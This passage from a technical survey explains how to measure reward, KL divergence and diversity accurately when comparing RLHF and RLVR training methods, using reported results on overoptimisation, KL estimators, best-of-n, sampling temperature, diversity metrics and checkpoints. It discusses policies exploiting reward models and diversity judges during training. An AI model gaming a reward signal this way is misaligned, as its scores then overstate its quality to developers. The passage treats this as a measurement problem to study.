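Matching two policies on reward or KL only works if both quantities are measured accurately. If a reward score is inflated or a KL estimate is incomplete, the policies aren't truly matched, and the gap in diversity partly reflects the difference in optimisation strength that matching was meant to remove.

### Reward

The training reward is the easiest reward to match and the least reliable. A reward model only approximates what people want, and training pushes the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Gao and colleagues studied this using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on the labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models. The training reward kept rising, but the gold reward rose and then fell.

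Two policies with the same training reward can therefore differ in quality, and the error can favour one method. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the policy had a higher training reward at a given KL, but no measurable gain in gold reward. Suppose someone matches a penalised run and an unpenalised run on training reward. The penalised run has the lower KL and, while gold reward is still rising, the lower gold reward too. It may well look more diverse, but partly because it has improved less. (Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.)

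The cheapest replacement for the training reward model is another reward model that was not used in training. It gives every response a graded score. But if it was trained on the same human comparisons as the training reward model, both may overrate the same responses.

A win rate is the share of a method's responses that a judge prefers to those of a fixed opponent. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each response with a reference answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also uses GPT-4 win rates in place of gold reward, because DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model. Win rates put all methods on one scale, but they level off near 100%. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can beat the reference model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, even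 when the same reward selects and judges the responses. That limit is 94% at n = 16 and 98% at n = 64, so large differences in optimisation can produce similar win rates. Using a stronger opponent spreads the scores out again.

For mathematics or code, a checker is harder to game than a judge, but it can miss errors. If it checks only the final answer, for example, it passes a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

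With any of these, the score may peak and then fall as training continues. One method can then have the same score at two optimization strengths, usually with less diversity at the greater one, so researchers who match methods by score should report which side of the peak each method is on.

Quality and diversity should also be measured on the same samples. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so values below 1 favour likely tokens. Suppose a policy gives the only correct answer to a prompt 60% of the time and two wrong answers 20% each. At temperature 1, its reward is 0.6 and two samples differ 56% of the time. If it always gives its most likely answer, its reward is 1 and its samples never differ. A paper that measured reward on the most likely answer and diversity at temperature 1 would plot a reward of 1 with 56% diversity. No policy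 can reach that point, because a policy that is always correct on this prompt always gives the same answer.

### Estimating KL from samples

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence between two language models, because it is a sum over every possible text. The usual Monte Carlo estimate draws $M$ responses from the policy and scores each one under both models:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{MC}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\pi(y^{(m)}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{(m)}\mid x)}$$

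KL can be estimated by averaging $-\log\rho$ over tokens sampled from the policy, where $\rho=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi$ for the sampled token. This estimate is right on average but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative number even though KL can't be negative. Many libraries instead use a variant called K3, which averages $\rho-1-\log\rho$. The added term, $\rho-1$, averages to zero, and the result is never negative. But $\rho$ becomes very large when the policy samples a token that is far more likely under the reference model.

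Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, propose a less noisy alternative. It keeps the sampled text, but at each position it replaces the log-ratio of the sampled token with the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}}=\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x,y^{(m)}_{<t})}$$

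where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This estimate is also right on average, never negative, and never noisier than the Monte Carlo one.

They compared the estimators on a GPT-2 model that DPO had trained to write positive film reviews, using 512 prompts and 4,000 samples per prompt. The Monte Carlo estimate and theirs both averaged 6.76 nats. With one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for Monte Carlo and 0.11 for theirs, and Monte Carlo would need about twice as many samples to match that. The K3 form, applied to whole responses, averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Plain Monte Carlo over several hundred prompts may therefore be good enough for one point on a plot. Their estimator matters more for KL on individual prompts, but it needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) reduces this requirement by computing the exact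 sum over only the most likely tokens and sampling the rest.

An estimator that measures KL correctly can still fail as a training penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that if a trainer adds the plain log-ratio directly to the loss, the gradient of the penalty averages to zero, so in expectation the penalty does not change the update, whatever the value of $\beta$.

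### Whole responses or single tokens

The KL of a whole response is the sum, over positions, of the expected KL between the next-token distributions, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states as a lemma. Longer responses therefore accumulate more KL, and two policies with the same per-token KL can have very different sequence-level KLs. If both have a KL of 0.05 nats per token, but one writes 100 tokens and the other 300, their sequence-level KLs are 5 and 15 nats.

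Per-token KL has the opposite problem, because it can fall when a policy adds boilerplate that the reference model would also have written at that point, even though the policy has drifted just as far. The fixed opening phrase from the previous section adds 4.6 nats to every response, which is 0.046 nats per token in a 100-token answer and about 0.015 in a 300-token answer.

Sequence-level KL is a better axis than per-token KL because it appears in the RLHF objective and in the results about optimal policies. Papers should also report per-token KL and mean response length. They should state how they averaged per-token KL, since dividing total KL by total tokens gives long responses more weight than averaging the per-token KL of each response.

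### The KL of best-of-n

Best-of-n has no trained weights to score, so researchers usually rely on the formula given earlier, $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. To see where it comes from, rank the reference model's possible responses by reward, and let $u$ be the share of probability at or below a given response. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n it has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the KL is

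$$\mathbb{E}[\log(nu^{n-1})]=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\mathbb{E}[\log u]=-1/n$ under that density. At n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

The calculation assumes that each response has a negligible probability and a unique reward. Beirami and colleagues prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound on the KL. Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and a policy that always returns it has a KL of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The true KL never exceeds this value, but the formula keeps growing with n.

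When rewards are all different, the error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the chance that two samples from the reference model are identical. To guarantee an error below 0.05 nats at n = 16, that chance must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Long stories should easily meet this condition, but short factual answers don't. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula was loose at n ≈ 20 for a question about the capital of France.

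A pass-or-fail reward causes the same trouble even for long answers, because many different answers tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it changes only the chance of passing, from $p$ to $q=1-(1-p)^n$. Its KL is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

This is again 0.69 nats at n = 16 for a reference model that passes half the time, however long and varied the solutions are.

Where rewards don't tie, Beirami and colleagues offer an estimator that uses $\varepsilon$, the reference model's probability for the response that best-of-n returned:

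$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\left(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\right)+\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

The KL estimate reduces to the usual formula for tiny $\varepsilon$ and approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for large $\varepsilon$. It followed the exact KL closely in the paper's tests, but the claim that it never falls below the true value on average is still a conjecture.

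They also consider sampling until a response reaches a reward threshold, which produces the floor-restricted policy of the previous section. If this takes $M$ draws, the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{M-1}$ is an unbiased estimate of the policy's KL (zero when the first draw succeeds).

Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves of reward against KL understate how well best-of-n performs, because the formula overstates its KL. On a plot of diversity against KL, the same error makes best-of-n look too diverse relative to other methods. Those methods usually lose diversity as KL grows, so a best-of-n point plotted at 1.84 nats instead of 0.69 is compared with less diverse outputs than it should be.

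### The distribution that users sample from

Sampling settings change the distribution defined by a model's weights. Besides temperature, common settings are top-k, which keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability is at least p. Diversity scores describe the sampled text, so the KL has to be computed for the distribution with these settings applied.

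Changing the sampling temperature can shift a model's measured entropy and KL substantially without any training. In the five-answer example, sampling the reference model at temperature 0.5 raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers each of the others from 0.125 to 0.05. Entropy falls from 1.386 to 0.778 nats, and the KL from the original distribution is 0.19 nats.

Truncation is easier to overlook. If top-k or top-p keeps a set $S$ of tokens, the sampler's probability for a kept token is $\pi(v)/\pi(S)$, and its log-ratio to the reference model is

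$$\log\pi(v)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v)-\log\pi(S)$$

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, returns log-probabilities from before truncation by default, as Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, note. An estimate from those numbers leaves out the last term. With k = 20 and p = 0.95, the 2-billion-parameter model they trained kept 99% of the probability on average. The missing term is then at least 0.01 nats per token, or 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which is more than the whole KL of the film-review model above. K3 doesn't avoid the problem. The documentation page PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that the estimate is unbiased only for tokens sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities the user supplies.

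Researchers can keep the KL consistent with the sampling settings in two ways. They can sample at temperature 1 without truncation and use the models' ordinary log-probabilities, so that an untrained copy of the reference model has zero KL. Or they can sample with the settings that users will have and include those settings in the policy's probabilities. An untrained copy then has a KL above zero, and every curve starts at that value. The reference distribution should stay untruncated, because the KL becomes infinite if the policy can produce a token that truncation has removed from the reference. The best-of-n formula also depends on the sampling settings. Kirk and colleagues drew candidates at temperature 0.7, so the formula would give the KL from the reference model at 0.7, not at 1.

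Sampling settings during training can also change diversity. Wang and colleagues trained models with truncated sampling and compared two ways of handling answers that exceeded the length limit. Leaving these answers out of the loss lowered entropy, while counting them as failures raised it. The entropy gap between the two approaches grew by about 0.02 nats per token with each training step, but there was almost no gap when they sampled without truncation. A study that compared two training methods using different rules for overlong answers could mistake this gap for an effect of the methods. Of 55 training frameworks and published recipes that disclosed their sampler, 7 used truncated sampling during training without correcting for it.

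### Measures of diversity

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three meanings of diversity. Variety is how many kinds of item there are, balance is how evenly the items are spread across the kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Common measures differ in how strongly they respond to each.

**Distinct n-grams.** An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The original distinct score divides the number of different n-grams by the total number, which penalises long text because words inevitably recur. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, introduced expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides the number of different tokens $N$ by the number expected from $C$ random draws out of a vocabulary of size $V$:

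$$\mathrm{EAD}=\frac{N}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

Across ten dialogue systems, its rank correlation with human ratings of diversity was 0.62 on one dataset and 0.65 on another, compared with 0.42 and 0.62 for the original score. The replies averaged only 8 to 11 tokens.

EAD depends on length for the small sets used to measure per-input diversity, although *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as independent of length. With the vocabulary of 30,522 that Liu and colleagues used, the expected number of distinct tokens is 1,559 out of 1,600 for 16 responses of 100 tokens, and 4,442 out of 4,800 for 16 responses of 300 tokens. Tripling the length therefore changes the correction by only 5%, while real text repeats common words far more than random draws do. EAD also doesn't distinguish a paraphrase from a new idea.

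**Mean embedding distance** is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of text embeddings. An embedding model such as Sentence-BERT turns each text into a vector, with similar meanings close together. Rewording affects this score less than it affects n-gram measures, but because the score averages over pairs, it is a poor measure of how many different answers there are.

**The Vendi score.** *The Vendi Score* (2022) puts the similarities between all $n$ samples in a matrix $K$ and defines the score as

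$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\left(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$. It acts as an effective number of distinct items, from 1 when all samples are identical to $n$ when they have nothing in common.

Suppose one policy gives two unrelated stock answers, eight times each, and another gives 16 different answers, each with a similarity of 7/15 to every other. The mean distance between answers is 0.53 for both policies, but the Vendi score is 2 for the first and 7.7 for the second. The Vendi score depends on the similarity function and on how much rare items count, which *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) makes adjustable.

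**Entailment-based diversity** uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Kirk and colleagues scored a set of sentences as more diverse when they contradicted each other more and entailed each other less. This measure detects opposing answers that use nearly the same words, but it suits fiction poorly because two unrelated plots neither entail nor contradict each other. A factual error can also raise the score.

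**Entropy.** Averaging $-\log\pi(y)$ over the policy's own samples estimates its entropy without an embedding model or judge. But entropy reflects variation in wording as much as in content. If a policy has 100 equally likely ways to phrase each answer, the phrasing adds $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, to its entropy, regardless of how many different answers it gives. Some papers report the average next-token entropy on a fixed set of texts, as Wang and colleagues did with responses from the initial model. This is convenient for tracking a training run, but the trained policy may no longer write those texts.

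Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on data where they changed variety, balance or disparity separately. Mean pairwise distance, the most widely used, did worse than several alternatives on all three, and a measure called Graph Entropy did best overall. Each of their datasets had 10,000 items, so the ranking may not hold for 16 responses to one prompt. They also found the same name used for different formulas, so a paper has to give the formula as well as the name.

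### Different wording or a different approach

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, tested whether such measures detect different ways of solving a math problem. They define two correct solutions as different approaches if the solutions differ in mathematical tools, in how the problem is set up, or in perspective, for example using coordinates instead of classical geometry.

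Seventeen annotators judged 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Each pair received two labels, which agreed for 80% of the pairs. Word-pair distance and embedding distance often got these pairs wrong. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of setup, which hides a change of approach, and light rewording led to larger distances between solutions with the same approach than between solutions with different approaches.

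To work at a larger scale, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. Its groupings matched the human labels on 85% of pairs, and 10 of the 12 mismatches were on pairs where the annotators had disagreed with each other. They then collected 469 problems with at least three workable approaches and checked how often each diversity measure scored the set with more approaches higher. The measures were good at distinguishing sets with one approach from sets with two, but much worse at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

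The next test was whether training methods that reward diversity keep more approaches. DQO rewards distance between embeddings, and DIVER rewards differences in either text or equations. Coverage below is the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions, so it is a quality-filtered measure.

| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Coverage, 3B | Accuracy, 7B model | Coverage, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
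| Untrained | 15.2% | 2.30 | 19.1% | 1.96 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.79 | 37.1% | 1.76 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 1.85 | 31.9% | 1.51 |
| DIVER, text | 28.2% | 1.52 | 38.4% | 1.52 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.88 | 39.4% | 1.57 |

DIVER maintained the text and equation diversity scores it rewarded, but the number of solution approaches fell. Between steps 25 and 100, 80.6% of the gain in textual diversity came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach. On the 7B model, plain GRPO kept more approaches than any of the methods with a diversity reward.

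This is good evidence against relying on surface measures, but it doesn't rank the training methods at equal reward. Each row is a single checkpoint. Accuracy comes from OlympiadBench, and coverage comes from 150 problems in another benchmark. The 3B models had to solve each of those problems at least 16 times at every checkpoint for it to be included, so they are probably the easier ones.

Lee and colleagues also tried rewarding the number of approaches directly, with a Qwen model as the judge during training. With one version of the reward, coverage fell by 18% from the untrained model when judged by Qwen, but by 38% when judged by GPT-5.2, which was not used in training. Policies can exploit a diversity score just as they can exploit a reward model, so a comparison should include at least one diversity measure that none of the methods trained on.

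### Length and sample size

Response length affects all three measurements. Longer responses have higher sequence-level KL and entropy and lower distinct n-gram scores, and a judge may rate their quality differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction in the training objective shifted the curve of win rate against KL but didn't stop overoptimisation. If one method produces longer responses, researchers can cut all responses to the same number of tokens and compute diversity again. This removes the direct effect of length on n-gram counts, but it compares only the openings of the responses, so the full-length scores are still necessary.

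The Vendi score, EAD and the number of distinct answers all depend on the number of samples per prompt, but the expected mean pairwise distance does not. A small sample also hides large differences in diversity. Sixteen draws from 100 equally likely answers contain 14.9 different ones on average, and sixteen from a million contain almost exactly 16. Each independent best-of-n output needs its own n draws, so 16 outputs at n = 16 take 256 draws per prompt.

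### What a paper should report

To put its results on a shared plot, a reader needs a paper to give:

- the reward model, judge or checker behind the quality score, and whether any method trained against it;
- the reference model, the KL estimator, and sequence-level KL together with mean response length;
- the temperature, truncation settings and length limit, in training and in evaluation, and whether the log-probabilities include them;
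- the formula for each diversity measure, with its embedding model or judge, and whether it drops responses that fail a quality test;
- the number of prompts and of samples per prompt, with standard errors;
- reward, KL and diversity from the same samples for every checkpoint, including the untrained reference model.

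## Tracing a curve for each method

Tracing a method's curve requires measuring reward, KL and diversity at several points. Researchers can produce these points by retraining with different KL coefficients, saving checkpoints along a single run, varying n in best-of-n, or varying the sampling temperature. Retraining takes far more compute than the other options, so it is useful to know when one of them can replace it.

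| Setting | Cost of another point, besides evaluation | What it varies | Can its curve replace retraining? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient β | A full training run | The price of drifting during training | It is retraining |
| Checkpoint | Storage | How long one run has trained | Sometimes, for the same method and settings |
| n in best-of-n | More samples from the reference model | How strictly the reward selects among them | No, but it is a strong benchmark |
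| Temperature | None | How strongly the policy favours likely tokens | No, but it is a necessary baseline |

### The temperature sweep in *Language GANs Falling Short*

The practice comes from a dispute about generative adversarial networks (GANs) that write text. In a text GAN, one network generates sentences and learns to fool a second network, which learns to tell them from human ones. The usual alternative is maximum-likelihood training, in which a model learns to predict each next token of real text. Many researchers expected GANs to write better, because a maximum-likelihood model is trained only on human text but has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, when it generates.

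Most of the GAN papers reported a quality score at one setting and ignored diversity. Later comparisons added a diversity score, but no model was ahead on both, so the scores didn't show which was best. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2020) proposed sampling from every model at a range of temperatures and comparing the resulting curves of quality against diversity.

Their synthetic task shows why this was needed. A small fixed network, the oracle, generates the training text. Because the oracle assigns an exact probability to any sentence, the average negative log-likelihood of a model's samples under the oracle measures their quality, and lower is better. LeakGAN, one of the stronger GANs, had a published score of 7.04. The maximum-likelihood model scored 9.40 at temperature 1.0, which looks much worse. At temperature 0.4, the same model scored 5.50, better than any GAN in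 the table. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, but it produced a single sequence repeatedly.

Caccia and colleagues measured diversity by the probability each model gives to held-out text, which is low if the model has lost some of the variety in the data. They plotted both scores over a range of temperatures and found that the maximum-likelihood model beat the GANs trained with reinforcement learning at every level of diversity. Only CoT, which has a similar objective to maximum likelihood, did about as well. On a news dataset, the maximum-likelihood model beat CoT too.

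The GANs had looked good at single points because their training lowered entropy, which dropped sharply as soon as the adversarial stage began. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model could produce much of the improvement in writing that earlier papers had credited to GANs.

The news result relies on weaker quality measures than the synthetic-data result. One of them, BLEU, counts short phrases that also occur in real text. When Caccia and colleagues set the temperature so that their model's BLEU score matched that of real news, many of the model's sentences made little sense. A second pair of measures, based on separately trained language models, gave the same ranking, so BLEU alone probably did not produce the result.

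### Why temperature cannot replace retraining

A temperature sweep needs no training, but it moves a policy in a different direction from a change in β. Suppose a policy has reached the optimum for some β, and its whole-response probabilities are then raised to the power $1/T$. The result is

$$\pi^*_\beta(y)^{1/T}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1/T}\,e^{\,r(y)/(\beta T)}$$

Retraining with a coefficient of $\beta T$ would give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/(\beta T)}$. Sampling at temperature $T$ gives the same reward term, but a temperature below 1 also sharpens the reference distribution. The two policies match only if the reference model is uniform, as in the four-response example.

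In the five-answer example, sampling the untrained reference model at temperature 0.5 cuts its entropy to 0.78 nats and raises its share of correct answers from 75% to 90%. A policy trained to the optimum at the same reward of 0.9 keeps much more diversity, with an entropy of 1.18 nats, because training lowers the probability of only the wrong answers.

Sampling the reference model at low temperature therefore gives a useful baseline. It shows how much reward comes just from favouring likely text, and an alignment method whose curve lies below it does worse than no alignment training.

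Language models also apply temperature to one token at a time, which differs from applying it to whole responses. Suppose a model begins a sentence with opening A 70% of the time and then picks evenly among four endings, so each sentence that starts with A has a probability of 17.5%. It begins with opening B the other 30% of the time, and B has only one ending, so the B sentence is the most likely one. At a whole-sequence temperature of 0.5, the probability of the B sentence rises from 30% to 42%. At a token-level temperature of 0.5, it falls to 16%, because the sampler sharpens the choice of opening before it picks an ending.

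Caccia and colleagues describe the general effect as a bias towards low entropy at the start of sentences. Exact whole-sequence temperature would require summing over every possible text, so they tried two approximations. One discarded sentences that the model itself found too unlikely, and the other used a randomised beam search, which keeps several candidate sentences at each step. Both gave slightly better trade-offs than token-level temperature. However, the first became exponentially slower as the threshold rose, and the second jumped a long way between beam sizes of 1, 2 and 3, so neither could trace a smooth curve cheaply. (Some alignment methods learn a whole-sequence temperature during training, and a later section covers them.)

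Temperature should change only at generation time. Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in their training temperature, and those trained at higher temperatures produced less varied text because they had adapted by sharpening their probabilities.

A different cheap sweep avoids exaggerating the reference model's preferences. From the formula for the optimum,

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi^*_\beta(y)^{\lambda}$$

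so one trained policy and its reference model determine the optimum at every other coefficient. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the trained policy, and a larger value imitates harder training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a token-by-token version of this result to adjust β for individual examples during DPO training. The same mixture could generate text at many values of λ, at the cost of running two models for every token. It would be a good substitute for retraining only if the trained policy were close to its optimum, and the token-by-token version has the same weakness as token-level temperature. Researchers who use it should train at least one more policy at another β to check the curve.

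### The KL coefficient and the adaptive controller

Retraining at several values of β is the most direct way to vary optimisation strength. The values need to span a wide range. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, human ratings were poor when β was 0 or 2, and best when it was around 0.01 to 0.02. Sweeps of β have given conflicting results on diversity, which a later section compares.

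β is only one of the settings that decide how good a run is. In the PPO sweep by Monteiro Paes and colleagues on safe answering, two runs shared a β of 0.05 and the other listed settings but had different learning rates. The largest reward gain was 0.92 with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ and 1.91 with $10^{-6}$. A sweep of β at a badly chosen learning rate would trace a curve well below what the method can do.

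Even identical settings can lead to different places. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early paper on RLHF for language models, found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL and adjusted β during training to reach it:

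$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

If the target is 8 nats and the policy is at 8.4, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. If the policy is at 12 nats, the clip limits the error to 0.2 and β rises by 2%, the most it can change in one update. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates. The target was 6 nats for a model trained to write descriptive text and 10 for one trained to write cheerful text.

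This controller is useful for matched-KL comparisons because runs with different seeds, and potentially different algorithms, end at the same KL. However, it matches only the average KL over prompts, and it can't reach a target higher than the policy would reach with no penalty. It can also make training unstable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), the reward of a PPO run with an adaptive controller began to fall partway through. The paper's explanation is that the policy had moved so far from its starting point that the KL term outweighed the reward.

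*Pixelis* (2026) uses a controller that also responds to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing, which is meant to reduce overshooting. It targets a KL of 0.15 per token, so two methods that both hit this target would still differ in sequence-level KL if their responses had different lengths.

Most developers no longer use such controllers. Lambert's course slides, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, describe a return to a small fixed β, or to no KL penalty at all in many recipes for reasoning models. The TRL library has deleted its adaptive controller. Without a penalty, there is no β to sweep, so checkpoints are the natural source of points for the curve.

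### Checkpoints along one run

Saving checkpoints during a single training run provides policies at many levels of optimisation and requires few extra resources. However, a checkpoint from partway through a run may not resemble a policy trained to the end with a stronger penalty.

The best evidence that the checkpoints of one unpenalised run trace the same reward curve as a sweep of β is Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty left the gold reward at a given KL unchanged. In their setup, a stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, much like stopping it early. But they didn't plot diversity, and their caution about training settings applies here too. Policies with equal reward and KL can differ in diversity, so anyone who relies on checkpoints should also train a run with a different β and check whether its diversity falls on the curve.

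Checkpoints also depend on the learning-rate schedule. Many runs gradually lower the learning rate to near zero, so a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through a long run comes from a period of large updates, whereas a run planned to end at that point would have finished with small updates.

Checkpoints saved at equal step intervals are unevenly spaced in KL. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a KL penalty, so about half of the final KL in such a run accumulates in the last 30% of steps.

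If only a few points are available, a fitted curve can estimate the reward between them. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward of reinforcement learning runs with $d\,(a-b\log d)$, where $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and $a$ and $b$ are constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the same form fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic. The formula describes only reward or win rate, so diversity between checkpoints still has to be measured.

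Following a run step by step also shows changes that can't be seen from its endpoint alone. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, object that earlier studies of lost diversity compared the base model only with the final checkpoint, which is just one product of the training method. They treated training itself as a sampling process, since the policy attempts every question several times in each pass over the data. As training went on, they counted the questions solved and the distinct answers produced so far, and compared these totals with those from an equal number of attempts by the base model. They did this for a Llama model and a Qwen model on two sets of maths problems.

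Early on, the models in training solved new questions faster than the untrained models. Their progress then slowed, and in the end they had solved fewer questions in total. They also produced fewer distinct answers, even to questions they had never solved. GRPO gets no direct training signal from a question when every attempt is wrong, because all the attempts get the same score. Updates on other questions must therefore have reduced the variety of answers to the unsolved ones. A comparison of the two endpoints would show the lower diversity but not the trained models' early lead.

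Song and colleagues also report pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is correct, at the best and final checkpoints. This score depends on accuracy as well as diversity. They compare plain GRPO with Batch, a method that penalises answers repeated within a group of attempts.

| Model and training problems | GRPO, best | Batch, best | GRPO, final | Batch, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
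| Llama, MATH | 0.465 | 0.467 | 0.395 | 0.426 |
| Llama, DAPO | 0.474 | 0.469 | 0.362 | 0.410 |
| Qwen, MATH | 0.634 | 0.629 | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 0.627 | 0.631 | 0.580 | 0.594 |

The methods differ by at most 0.005 at their best checkpoints, with neither consistently ahead. At the final checkpoint, Batch leads in every row. On this score, Batch therefore mostly protects against training for too long, and a team that stops at the best checkpoint would gain little from it. The methods may still not be equivalent despite their similar peaks, because pass@32 can peak early, before either method has changed the model much.

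Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found an even clearer case in which late training reduced diversity and barely improved accuracy. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems for 20 epochs (passes over the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, its average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. On a plot of pass@256 against accuracy, this part of the run is an almost vertical drop. The difference in pass@256 between these two checkpoints is larger than the difference many papers report between methods.

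Their explanation is that most late updates go to problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem 1 time in 8, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. Raising that rate further can't improve pass@256, but the update still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. In support of this, training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder benchmarks.

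They proposed a method called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), which skips most problems that the model already solves. It builds on W-RF, a form of reinforcement learning that gives less weight to correct answers and so relies more on penalising wrong ones. Unusually, they also report W-RF stopped at several points, which gives the baseline a short curve:

| Policy | OlympiadBench, accuracy | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, accuracy | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
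|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| W-RF, 10 epochs | 37.3% | 74.9% | 37.6% | 78.3% |
| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

On OlympiadBench, BBG leads the fully trained W-RF baseline by 4.8 points in pass@256 but is less accurate. Stopping W-RF at 10 epochs gives it almost the same accuracy as BBG and reduces BBG's lead to 3.6 points. On MinervaMath, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 2.8. On MATH-500, an easier benchmark, stopping W-RF at 10 epochs gives exactly BBG's accuracy of 75.6% and reduces the lead from 2.2 points to 0.6. Chen and colleagues therefore have reasonable evidence that, on the harder problems, BBG does more than early stopping would, though they have only a single point for BBG rather than a curve.

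### Best-of-n and the ceiling

We can trace the whole reward curve for best-of-n from one pool of samples. If we draw $N$ responses to a prompt from the reference model and rank them from lowest reward to highest, the response with rank $i$ is the best in a random subset of $n$ responses with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. The average reward weighted by these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the best-of-n reward for every $n$ up to $N$. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind.

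Diversity takes more samples to measure because each output needs its own n candidates. A pool of 10,000 samples provides 625 separate outputs at n = 16, but only 10 at n = 1,000. Large KL divergences are also impractical for best-of-n, since each extra nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Gao and colleagues used n up to 60,000 to reach roughly 10 nats. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain in reward, so the two methods' curves often overlap more on a reward axis than on a KL axis.

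A pool of reference samples can also show how much reward any method could reach at a given KL. The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the same reweighting can be applied to the samples. Each response gets a weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j}e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

and the estimates for the optimal policy are

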